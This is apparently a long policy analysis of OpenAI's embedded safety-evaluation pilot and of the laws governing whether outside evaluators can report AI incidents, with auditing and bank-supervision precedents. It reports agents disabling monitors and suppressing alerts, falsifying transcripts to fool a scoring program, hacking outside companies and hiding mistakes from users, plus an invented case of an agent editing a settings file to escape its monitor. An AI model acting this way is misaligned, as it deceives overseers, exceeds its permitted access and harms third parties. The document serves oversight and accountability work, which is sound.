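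The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Staff told the Hugging Face investigators about the models' tendency to set up message boards. An engineer with similar information now has to consider that METR's main contact lost his job and says he never found out what he did wrong. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help honest employees whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

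### What the four assessors will do

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November programme gives each assessor a particular task and the access OpenAI thinks the task needs. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". It presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and, as thezvi points out, does not mention Altman's promise.

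| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
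| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo will have the largest team whose size is public. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims about "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

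- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not produce subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

OpenAI has already published one example of what Apollo might look for. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide mistakes from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

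*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) had recommended building evaluations around a developer's claims. This method has a clear advantage for finding incidents because one good example can disprove the third claim, though confirming that claim is far harder. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed which models and periods the team can examine, so if Apollo finds no subversion, readers will learn little about other models or periods.

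METR will look at reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI wants it to look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and experiment on checkpoints from it. This really improves on the Hugging Face investigation, where the questions were fixed and the model was missing. The run's records are also a good place to look because the message boards had appeared in training too.

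OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's work under their agreement will be narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had said that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI has also agreed, so far only in preliminary terms, to a second METR assessment of the monitors that watch its agents.

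Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work on site for six weeks from early December. It will study OpenAI's alignment tests more than the models. This could be useful to anyone relying on those tests, because a company can run hundreds of tests for deception and still miss it if its models can easily recognise the tests.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less likely than the other three to tell the public about an incident.

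### From an engineer's remark to a published report

Suppose the agent that edited a settings file to escape its monitor was running at OpenAI. The engineer who found the edit mentions it to one of Apollo's evaluators. He says he restored the file and wrote a short ticket, and that as far as he knows nobody followed up.

Something like this could easily happen. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Some of the 80 may already be public, but the allegation suggests that OpenAI's engineers have plenty of incidents they could mention.

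Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest names for the list. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches an evaluator, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the two have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI might well agree to the conversation, but if the engineer isn't on the list, he may drop the subject once he learns that his employer will hear about it, particularly if he remembers what happened to Korbak.

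If he does talk, Apollo still cannot simply publish what he said. In disclosure terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo explains that it can use information from employee discussions only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo establishes the fact independently. The remark could therefore end in several ways:

| What happens | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI attests that the agent disabled its monitor | The incident, without any confidential details that OpenAI redacts |
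| Apollo finds the ticket or the logs in records it can already access | The incident as its own finding, with the same kind of redactions |
| OpenAI declines to attest, and Apollo can't find proof | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |
| OpenAI withholds the relevant logs on security grounds | That there was a question it could not assess |
| The engineer decides not to talk | Nothing, because Apollo never hears of the incident |

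There is good reason to require more than the engineer's remark, because he may have misunderstood what he saw, or somebody may have told the agent to edit the file. If OpenAI attests to the incident, readers don't have to rely on one person's memory, and the company would look very bad if its statement turned out to be false.

Attestations filled gaps in the evidence in the Hugging Face investigation. In Apollo's pilot, the need for an attestation can also keep information out of a report, because OpenAI can decline to confirm what its own engineer told the evaluators.

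Apollo's right to disclose a refusal makes refusing less attractive to OpenAI, but it's unclear how much Apollo could reveal about the request. If it could write only that OpenAI had declined to attest to a fact relevant to internal use, readers wouldn't learn that the request was about whether an agent had disabled its monitor. They also couldn't tell whether OpenAI refused because the story was false, because it couldn't establish the truth, or because the truth was embarrassing.

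If Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI will also learn that somebody has talked. If only a few approved employees knew about the settings file, managers could probably guess who. Apollo could try to protect the engineer by looking for the logs first and going to OpenAI only if that failed. This would work best if the incident involved a model and period Apollo was already examining. If it happened a month before that period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for help or leave the incident out.

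Access to Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging tool, would often solve this problem. The engineer had probably discussed the strange edit with colleagues at the time, and Apollo could use those messages to confirm his story without relying on him. But none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, quoted in the NPR report on Boise State Public Radio.

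### Redactions and disputes

Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. For example, it could not cut the sentence about the disabled monitor just because the sentence would make the company look careless. It might reasonably remove the name of the settings file or an explanation of how the agent got permission to edit it, since either could help another agent do the same.

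The protection is weaker than it sounds because almost everything about an internal incident is both unflattering and confidential. If OpenAI wanted to cut a fact because it was unflattering, it could usually cite confidentiality instead. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how well readers can assess them, so an aggressive cut would have some downside for OpenAI. The same problem arises when OpenAI withholds records. UA.News reports that OpenAI can do this for technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the data looks bad.

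The engineer's remark could be handled quite differently if he made it to someone from Transluce. The nonprofit says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has editorial control over its report but cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the agent in the invented case ran on an internal-only model, Transluce would have to leave it out of the public report. Under these terms, Transluce also could not have published findings about the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

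Transluce can get such a finding to someone senior because it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If it disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it starts with its contact at the company and can then go to executives and the committee, though it can also go to the committee directly. Reporting to the committee is better than leaving the finding with a manager who might want to ignore it. The committee could demand an explanation for the disabled monitor, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public would depend on it to disclose anything further.

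Transluce's announcement does not mention a right to warn a regulator or a victim. The engineer might be able to go to a regulator himself, with whatever protection whistleblower law gives him.

Reporting the incident through publication could also take months. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and a second on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning. The disabled monitor would belong in the second report. That delay may be acceptable to a legislator who wants to know whether AI companies control their agents, but it is much too long if the agent copied a password before it switched off the monitor and still has it.

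### Conflicts of interest

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. Staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company has good reason to check the people it allows near its most sensitive models, but it could also use this power to reject evaluators it expects to be difficult. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

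The prospect of a later job at OpenAI can also create a conflict of interest, because it gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient. One remedy is a cooling-off period, during which evaluators cannot take a job with the company they assessed. Transluce's announcement does not include one, although its separate independence policy may address the issue. The announcement also gives no deadline for OpenAI to finish reviewing the report. Without a deadline, a company could delay the release of an unfavorable finding without redacting it.

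Goodfire shows how close an assessor and a developer can get. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Readers of its findings should still know about the offer, because Goodfire might reconsider one day and so has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

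### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

The pilot does not provide employee-like access in any ordinary sense, and Transluce says its own terms do not. An OpenAI safety researcher can presumably message a colleague about a strange log without first getting the company's approval. After his dismissal, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

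Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms. Some variation makes sense, because an interpretability researcher and someone reviewing alignment tests don't need the same records. Anthropic also gives its evaluators different levels of access, but at least one of them, METR, has close to an employee's access, which OpenAI gives to none of its assessors.

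OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company says in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

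The industry has no agreed standard, but OpenAI had several proposals to work from, including those from METR and from Charnock and colleagues. Transluce plans to document its terms using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' operating conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum has published.

The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI gave less access than Altman had promised. He promised employee-like access without making it depend on an industry standard. Anthropic gave METR that kind of access a month before OpenAI's announcement, when there was no agreed standard either.

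The best argument for OpenAI is that a narrow pilot may still find something important, so the access shouldn't be dismissed even though OpenAI should have given more. METR can experiment on checkpoints from OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Apollo can examine records of internal use that evaluators have rarely seen. As thezvi notes, OpenAI allowed this voluntarily, and a company might sensibly test its security arrangements before letting outsiders search its systems more freely.

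The pilot is also not a substitute for what Altman promised. Apollo Research had called in September for the same access as an employee, but it accepted a narrower pilot as an ambitious first step. This is reasonable for an evaluator that expects to learn something and can tell readers about the limits, but those limits already look likely to affect the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

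The clearest sign that OpenAI may provide more access is its agreement with Transluce to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. Transluce can also ask for more access during its six weeks, and it says it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses most of those requests, its promise to deepen access will be much harder to believe.

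## What the law lets or makes an evaluator report

California lets an evaluator who learns of a serious AI incident report it to the state but does not require her to, and her contract with the developer may forbid it. American and British whistleblower laws mainly protect people from their own employers, so they offer little protection to a METR or Apollo researcher who fears losing access to a lab, while European law offers more.

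### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. All these companies must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

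Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
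- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

An agent's break-in at another company that hurts no one is therefore reportable only if it meets the last definition. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents falsified their transcripts to fool OpenAI's scoring program. The exception for tests may not apply, because the benchmark was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that tricking a scoring program didn't make a catastrophe more likely. That argument would support Arnold and Llerena's view that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the attack.

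The invented case, in which an agent edits a settings file to escape its monitor, is harder still to fit into the law. The lab would have to decide whether the edit was deceptive and whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe. If the lab decided that the edit showed no greater risk, it would have no duty to tell the state that it had considered the question.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and it does not exclude evaluators. A report should give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

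Officials can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. But California's public records law does not cover these reports, and the office's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. An evaluator who used this route might therefore alert an authority without the public learning which lab was involved.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

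The definition does not specify whose employee the person must be. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic is employed by METR, and her job is to assess these risks, so a lawyer could argue that she qualifies. A court would more likely limit the protection to the developer's own staff. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, expressly included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who assessed risks, but SB 53 does not.

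California's general whistleblower law may protect the researcher if METR punishes her for going to the authorities, but it wouldn't stop Anthropic from ending METR's access.

### Whether a contract can silence an evaluator

Courts generally enforce confidentiality agreements between businesses. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published allow disclosures that the law requires, but SB 53 only permits an evaluator to report, so that exception would not help her. Other legal rules might:

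| Rule | What it does for an evaluator | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Lets an individual disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or lawyer to report a suspected violation of law | Blocks claims under trade secret law, but does not mention claims for breach of contract |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 | Stops anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to keep an individual from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation | The incident must bear on securities law, for example because a company misled investors about it |
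| Subpoena or court order | Can compel her to hand over what she has, despite the contract | Somebody in authority must know to ask |
| Public policy | Lets a court refuse to enforce a promise that would conceal serious wrongdoing | She may not know whether she was protected until after the lab has sued her |

The SEC rule also covers people who are not employees. In 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid an $18 million penalty over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the SEC. The rule will matter more to evaluators as AI labs sell shares to the public.

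In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a federal appeals court refused on public policy grounds to enforce a confidentiality promise. The operators of an oil well had hired a surveying company that agreed to keep its results confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbour's land. The surveyors told the neighbour, and the operators sued them for breach of contract. The court reasoned that enforcing the promise would help conceal the taking of somebody else's oil.

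That case closely resembles one in which an evaluator warns a hospital that a lab's agent has stolen its passwords, but it applied Oklahoma law, so a California court need not follow it. The evaluator's situation also differs because computer crime laws usually require intent, and a lab whose agent attacked a hospital without instructions may not have committed a crime. If nobody clearly broke the law, the evaluator may have trouble using legal exceptions designed for reporting lawbreaking.

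A contract therefore probably could not stop an evaluator from privately warning the authorities about a crime or an immediate danger to life. But it probably could stop her from telling a journalist about a near miss, or from reporting the disabled monitor in the invented case, which hurt nobody and broke no obvious law. An evaluator with a good legal defence might still keep quiet, because fighting a lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would ruin most nonprofits.

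### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He had already opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. No court has ruled on the claims.

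In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The complaint's opening paragraphs also allege that "OpenAI and third parties" found more attacks by OpenAI's agents after July, but they do not identify any evaluator who reported an incident to the state.

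OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, which are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. California says the total is higher than both the number OpenAI had publicly disclosed and the number outside researchers had found on their own, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

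Evaluators may have known about some of the 80 incidents without being free to describe them. If the 80 include the internal incidents that OpenAI described to METR in June, METR knew about those before the state's investigation began.

California Attorney General Bonta can legally demand documents from OpenAI, but he says he has received few. His office alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified.

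The state could try to subpoena the evaluators as well. OpenAI's published contract terms would allow an evaluator to comply. A subpoena would work best with an evaluator who had kept detailed records, since one whom the lab had barred from taking copies offsite might have little to hand over. Frequent subpoenas could also lead labs to show evaluators less, so the state would do well to save them for serious cases.

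An evaluator can also approach the California Attorney General's Office without waiting for a subpoena. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invites anyone with information about the Hugging Face attack, or "any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks", to use its reporting page. This category is much broader than SB 53's critical safety incidents because it doesn't require a death or an increased risk of catastrophe. However, the invitation does not release evaluators from their contracts.

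One allegation closely resembles the invented case. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta noting that in early October OpenAI said it had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This information, too, came from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing it, especially as the state then used the disclosure against it in court. Other labs may conclude they should publish less, which would make an evaluator's independent right to report more valuable.

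The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not directly under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. But SB 53 covers few incidents, so the decision not to sue under it directly makes sense.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

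Private groups have less evidence to work with than the state. Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations prepared their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police. It cites news coverage for all three allegations. An evaluator's published incident reports would give such plaintiffs better evidence, so labs have another reason to want control over what evaluators write.

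Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. A coalition of state attorneys general had asked the company to protect employees from retaliation if they reported unlawful or harmful conduct, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Evaluators who report such conduct would also benefit from an assurance that the company won't retaliate.

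### Other state laws and bills

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with California's 15 days. The duty to report belongs to the developer, not to an evaluator it has invited in.

New York's general whistleblower law covers some independent contractors as well as employees, so it might give some protection to a consultant whom OpenAI hired directly. It probably would not protect a METR employee working at OpenAI, because METR is her employer.

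Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could help outsiders see records that evaluators now see only by invitation, but an auditor who comes once a year might not discover an incident until many months after it happened. The state would then learn of it promptly only if the auditor had to report it immediately.

The 2025 versions of two California bills dealt with who may check AI companies. SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. These organisations would have reported to the attorney general and the legislature every year, mostly on general risks and how well developers were managing them. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Auditors would have given their own reports to the company under audit. Rules like these could make auditors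 more trustworthy, but an auditor who reports only to the client does not inform anyone outside the company about incidents.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

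Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code sets deadlines for a first report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

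The Hugging Face attack seems to fall under the five-day deadline, but OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report what most of the agents did. Those agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market.

The Code also asks companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A company can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searches properly and can't find a suitable evaluator. The company sends the AI Office a report on the model, along with any available evaluator reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluator's findings can therefore reach a regulator, but the company delivers them, and its contract with the evaluator can limit what it shares. The Code does not require the evaluator to report incidents.

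The EU's Whistleblower Directive is much more useful to evaluators. It protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including those who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement is not liable if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, and no contract can take this protection away. They can report directly to an authority, and they can go public if the authority fails to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

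The directive protects people who report breaches of law, though, and an incident is not always a breach. If an agent disables a monitor without causing harm, that may not be a breach. The directive also operates through the national laws of EU countries, and a METR researcher working in San Francisco could not count on a California court to apply them. The directive would be much more useful to someone testing models in Paris or Dublin.

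### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report information that they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety, if they also reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. This protection covers civil servants at AISI but not staff of the intelligence agencies. It does not cover a disclosure that is itself a crime, so AISI staff with access to intelligence material must also consider the Official Secrets Act.

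A British employer cannot use a contract with a worker to prevent a protected disclosure, but this rule does not cover agreements between organisations. AISI could not lawfully silence a researcher who had found a serious danger in a lab's records, yet AISI's own agreement with the lab would remain in force. The same applies to Apollo's employees in Britain and its contract with OpenAI.

Someone an agency supplies to a lab may count as the lab's worker for these purposes. An evaluator who takes instructions from Apollo would find this harder to argue, even if she spent four months in OpenAI's offices. She might instead argue that her disclosure served the public interest, which English courts can accept as a defence to breach of confidence. As in the United States, she might have to test that defence in court.

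### Federal policy in the United States

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September describe it as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", and it is voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord includes independent evaluation, but an evaluator could not use it to get records from a lab or to escape a confidentiality agreement. The FRONTIER Act is a bill, so unless Congress passes it, it neither requires evaluators to report nor protects them if they do.

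A voluntary commitment can still have legal consequences if a company misleads people about keeping it. California's case against OpenAI alleges in part that the company gave false assurances about its monitoring. A company that advertised independent evaluation while hiding important records from its evaluators might face a similar claim. The state would first need to learn of the hidden records, and the evaluators might be the only outsiders who knew that something was missing.

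## Should evaluators have a duty to report? Auditors and bank examiners as precedents

If an auditor finds serious lawbreaking at an American public company and the company fails to deal with it, her firm eventually has to report it to the regulator, even if the audit contract promises confidentiality. An AI evaluator has no such duty, and her contract with the lab may require her to stay quiet.

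Auditing and bank supervision are the obvious models for a duty to report, and their long histories show how such a duty can fail.

### Company auditors

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995. The text in the U.S. Code sets out a series of steps in which the regulator, the SEC, comes last:

1. The auditor comes across information suggesting that the company may have broken a law. The audit firm works out whether this is likely and how it could affect the company's accounts.
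2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the firm tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The firm reports to the full board if the lawbreaking has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers have not taken proper action, and the firm expects to have to qualify its opinion or resign as a result.
4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
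5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It can resign, but it still has to send the report.

Without the last step, an auditor could resign quietly and leave the problem to its successor. No private party can sue the firm over what it says in the report, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one. Auditors also have to look for lawbreaking that directly affects the accounts, so they can't avoid the duty to report by choosing not to look.

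The process can still be slow, because the one-day deadlines begin only when the board receives the auditor's report, and managers have some time before that to correct the problem. That delay may be acceptable for false accounts, but it would be far too long if an AI agent had stolen a hospital's passwords and was still using them.

Auditors and companies rarely reach the final steps. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025), the regulator has received about five reports a year over 29 years, although the duty covers thousands of companies. Federal paperwork rules do not count a requirement that produces fewer than ten reports a year as a "collection of information", so the SEC let the requirement's paperwork approval lapse in 2021.

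The SEC attributes the low number to the high threshold for a report, but some companies may also fix problems before anyone has to tell the SEC, so the number alone doesn't show how well the duty works. The SEC says the duty gives auditors extra leverage to make managers correct illegal acts, and that companies are unlikely to tell the public something that contradicts a report the SEC already has. Compliance Week calls Section 10A a "quiet but powerful force". These benefits are plausible, but the SEC described them while asking to renew the paperwork approval, and nobody can count the problems that companies fixed because they feared a report. FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms* describes the SEC using Section 10A against audit firms more often, which suggests the SEC thinks some auditors have kept quiet when they shouldn't have.

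The reports are also secret. The SEC treats them like the records of a law enforcement investigation, so journalists generally can't get them under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Bank examiners

America's main bank regulators have long assigned teams of examiners to the largest banks, often with desks in the bank's offices. Federal law entitles examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs. A bank can't restrict them to agreed dates, the way OpenAI restricted the Hugging Face investigators. A bank can show examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule for evaluators would solve one of the problems with METR's terms at Anthropic.

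An examiner who finds a weakness raises it with the bank, and managers have to respond. If they do too little, the regulator can lower the bank's confidential rating, restrict its business or issue a formal order. The public usually hears only about the formal order. Everything before that is confidential supervisory information, which the bank can't publish without the regulator's permission. An examiner who leaks it may lose her job or face prosecution.

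Bank examiners already work for the authorities, so they don't need a duty to report to them. They also have much more power than METR's team at Anthropic, which has no legal right to be there and can't order the company to do anything. But METR, unlike a bank examiner, can publish what it finds about an incident.

Secrecy makes sense in banking because depositors who learn that a bank is weak may all withdraw their money at once and destroy a bank that could have recovered.

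When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the problems, but the review concluded that they had not fully appreciated how serious the problems were or made the bank fix them quickly enough. Investors and depositors didn't know about the findings, so they couldn't put pressure on the bank or its regulator over them.

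A similar case is Wells Fargo, whose staff opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. An internal review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found that its examiners knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. The regulator did not penalise the bank over the accounts until 2016.

So excellent access and the ability to report directly to the authorities don't guarantee that anyone will act. AI regulators would also have less justification than bank regulators for keeping problems secret for long. A lab has no depositors whose sudden withdrawals could ruin it, though publishing a weakness before the lab has fixed it could help attackers.

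### The British duty on auditors

British law requires the auditors of banks, insurers and certain other financial firms to report serious problems directly to the regulator. An American auditor usually has to wait until the firm's board has failed to act.

British bank auditors were allowed to report to the regulator before they were required to. The Bank of England had to rescue Johnson Matthey Bankers in 1984, and Parliament responded with the Banking Act 1987, which let auditors speak to the Bank without breaching their duty of confidentiality to a client. In 1991, regulators closed the fraud-ridden Bank of Credit and Commerce International. Lord Bingham's inquiry into its supervision recommended making such reporting a duty, and the government did so in 1994.

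The current duty comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and regulations made under it. An auditor has to report if she reasonably believes that the firm may have broken a regulatory requirement and that this could be of material significance to the regulator. She also has to report if she believes the firm may not be able to stay in business. If she reports in good faith, she doesn't breach any duty of confidentiality.

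Auditors have not always done this. In 2011, a House of Lords committee said bank auditors and regulators had met so rarely in the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis that it was a "dereliction of duty" by both. In 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority fined PwC £15 million for not reporting its suspicion that an investment firm, London Capital & Finance, might be involved in fraud. PwC had eventually satisfied itself that the firm's accounts were accurate, but the law still required it to report the suspicion. The investment firm collapsed in 2019, owing more than 11,000 investors about £237 million.

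This was the first time the Financial Conduct Authority had fined an audit firm. It seems more likely that regulators struggle to discover what an auditor suspected and didn't tell them than that almost all auditors comply.

### The case for a duty on AI evaluators

California law is now roughly where British law was in 1987, except that its permission to report doesn't clearly override an evaluator's contract. A duty to report would handle this conflict much better, because OpenAI's published contract terms let evaluators disclose what the law requires. An evaluator with a legal duty could report an incident without first persuading a court that public policy overrides her contract.

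A duty would also make reporting less of a personal betrayal, because a lab has less reason to resent an evaluator who had to call the authorities than one who chose to. The lab would gain little by switching evaluators, since the next one would have the same duty. Irregular knew in July that models from four labs had broken into real companies, but Google's case became public only in September. If Irregular had had a duty to report, it could have told an authority about Google's model without worrying that its other clients would think it indiscreet.

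Publication alone can't replace a duty to report. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer. A duty to report would be most useful at the higher levels, because an evaluator with only two weeks of API access will rarely see an internal incident.

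Section 10A would need changes before it could work for AI. It covers only "illegal acts", and an AI incident may break no law. In the invented case, in which an agent edits a settings file to escape its monitor, the reporting process might never start. Even if it did, management could say it had fixed the problem, since the engineer had already restored the file, and the regulator would hear nothing. Leaving the regulator uninformed would be a mistake, because a regulator that knew of similar edits at several labs could warn the others.

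### An example with numbers

Suppose that AI labs have 100 incidents in a year. Evaluators' access covers 30 of them. They notice 60% of those, or 18, and their contracts let them disclose half of what they notice. So nine incidents get out:

100 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 9

These numbers are invented, but they help to show how a duty interacts with access.

| Situation | Within access | Noticed | Reported |
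|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| Access doubles | 60 | 36 | 18 |
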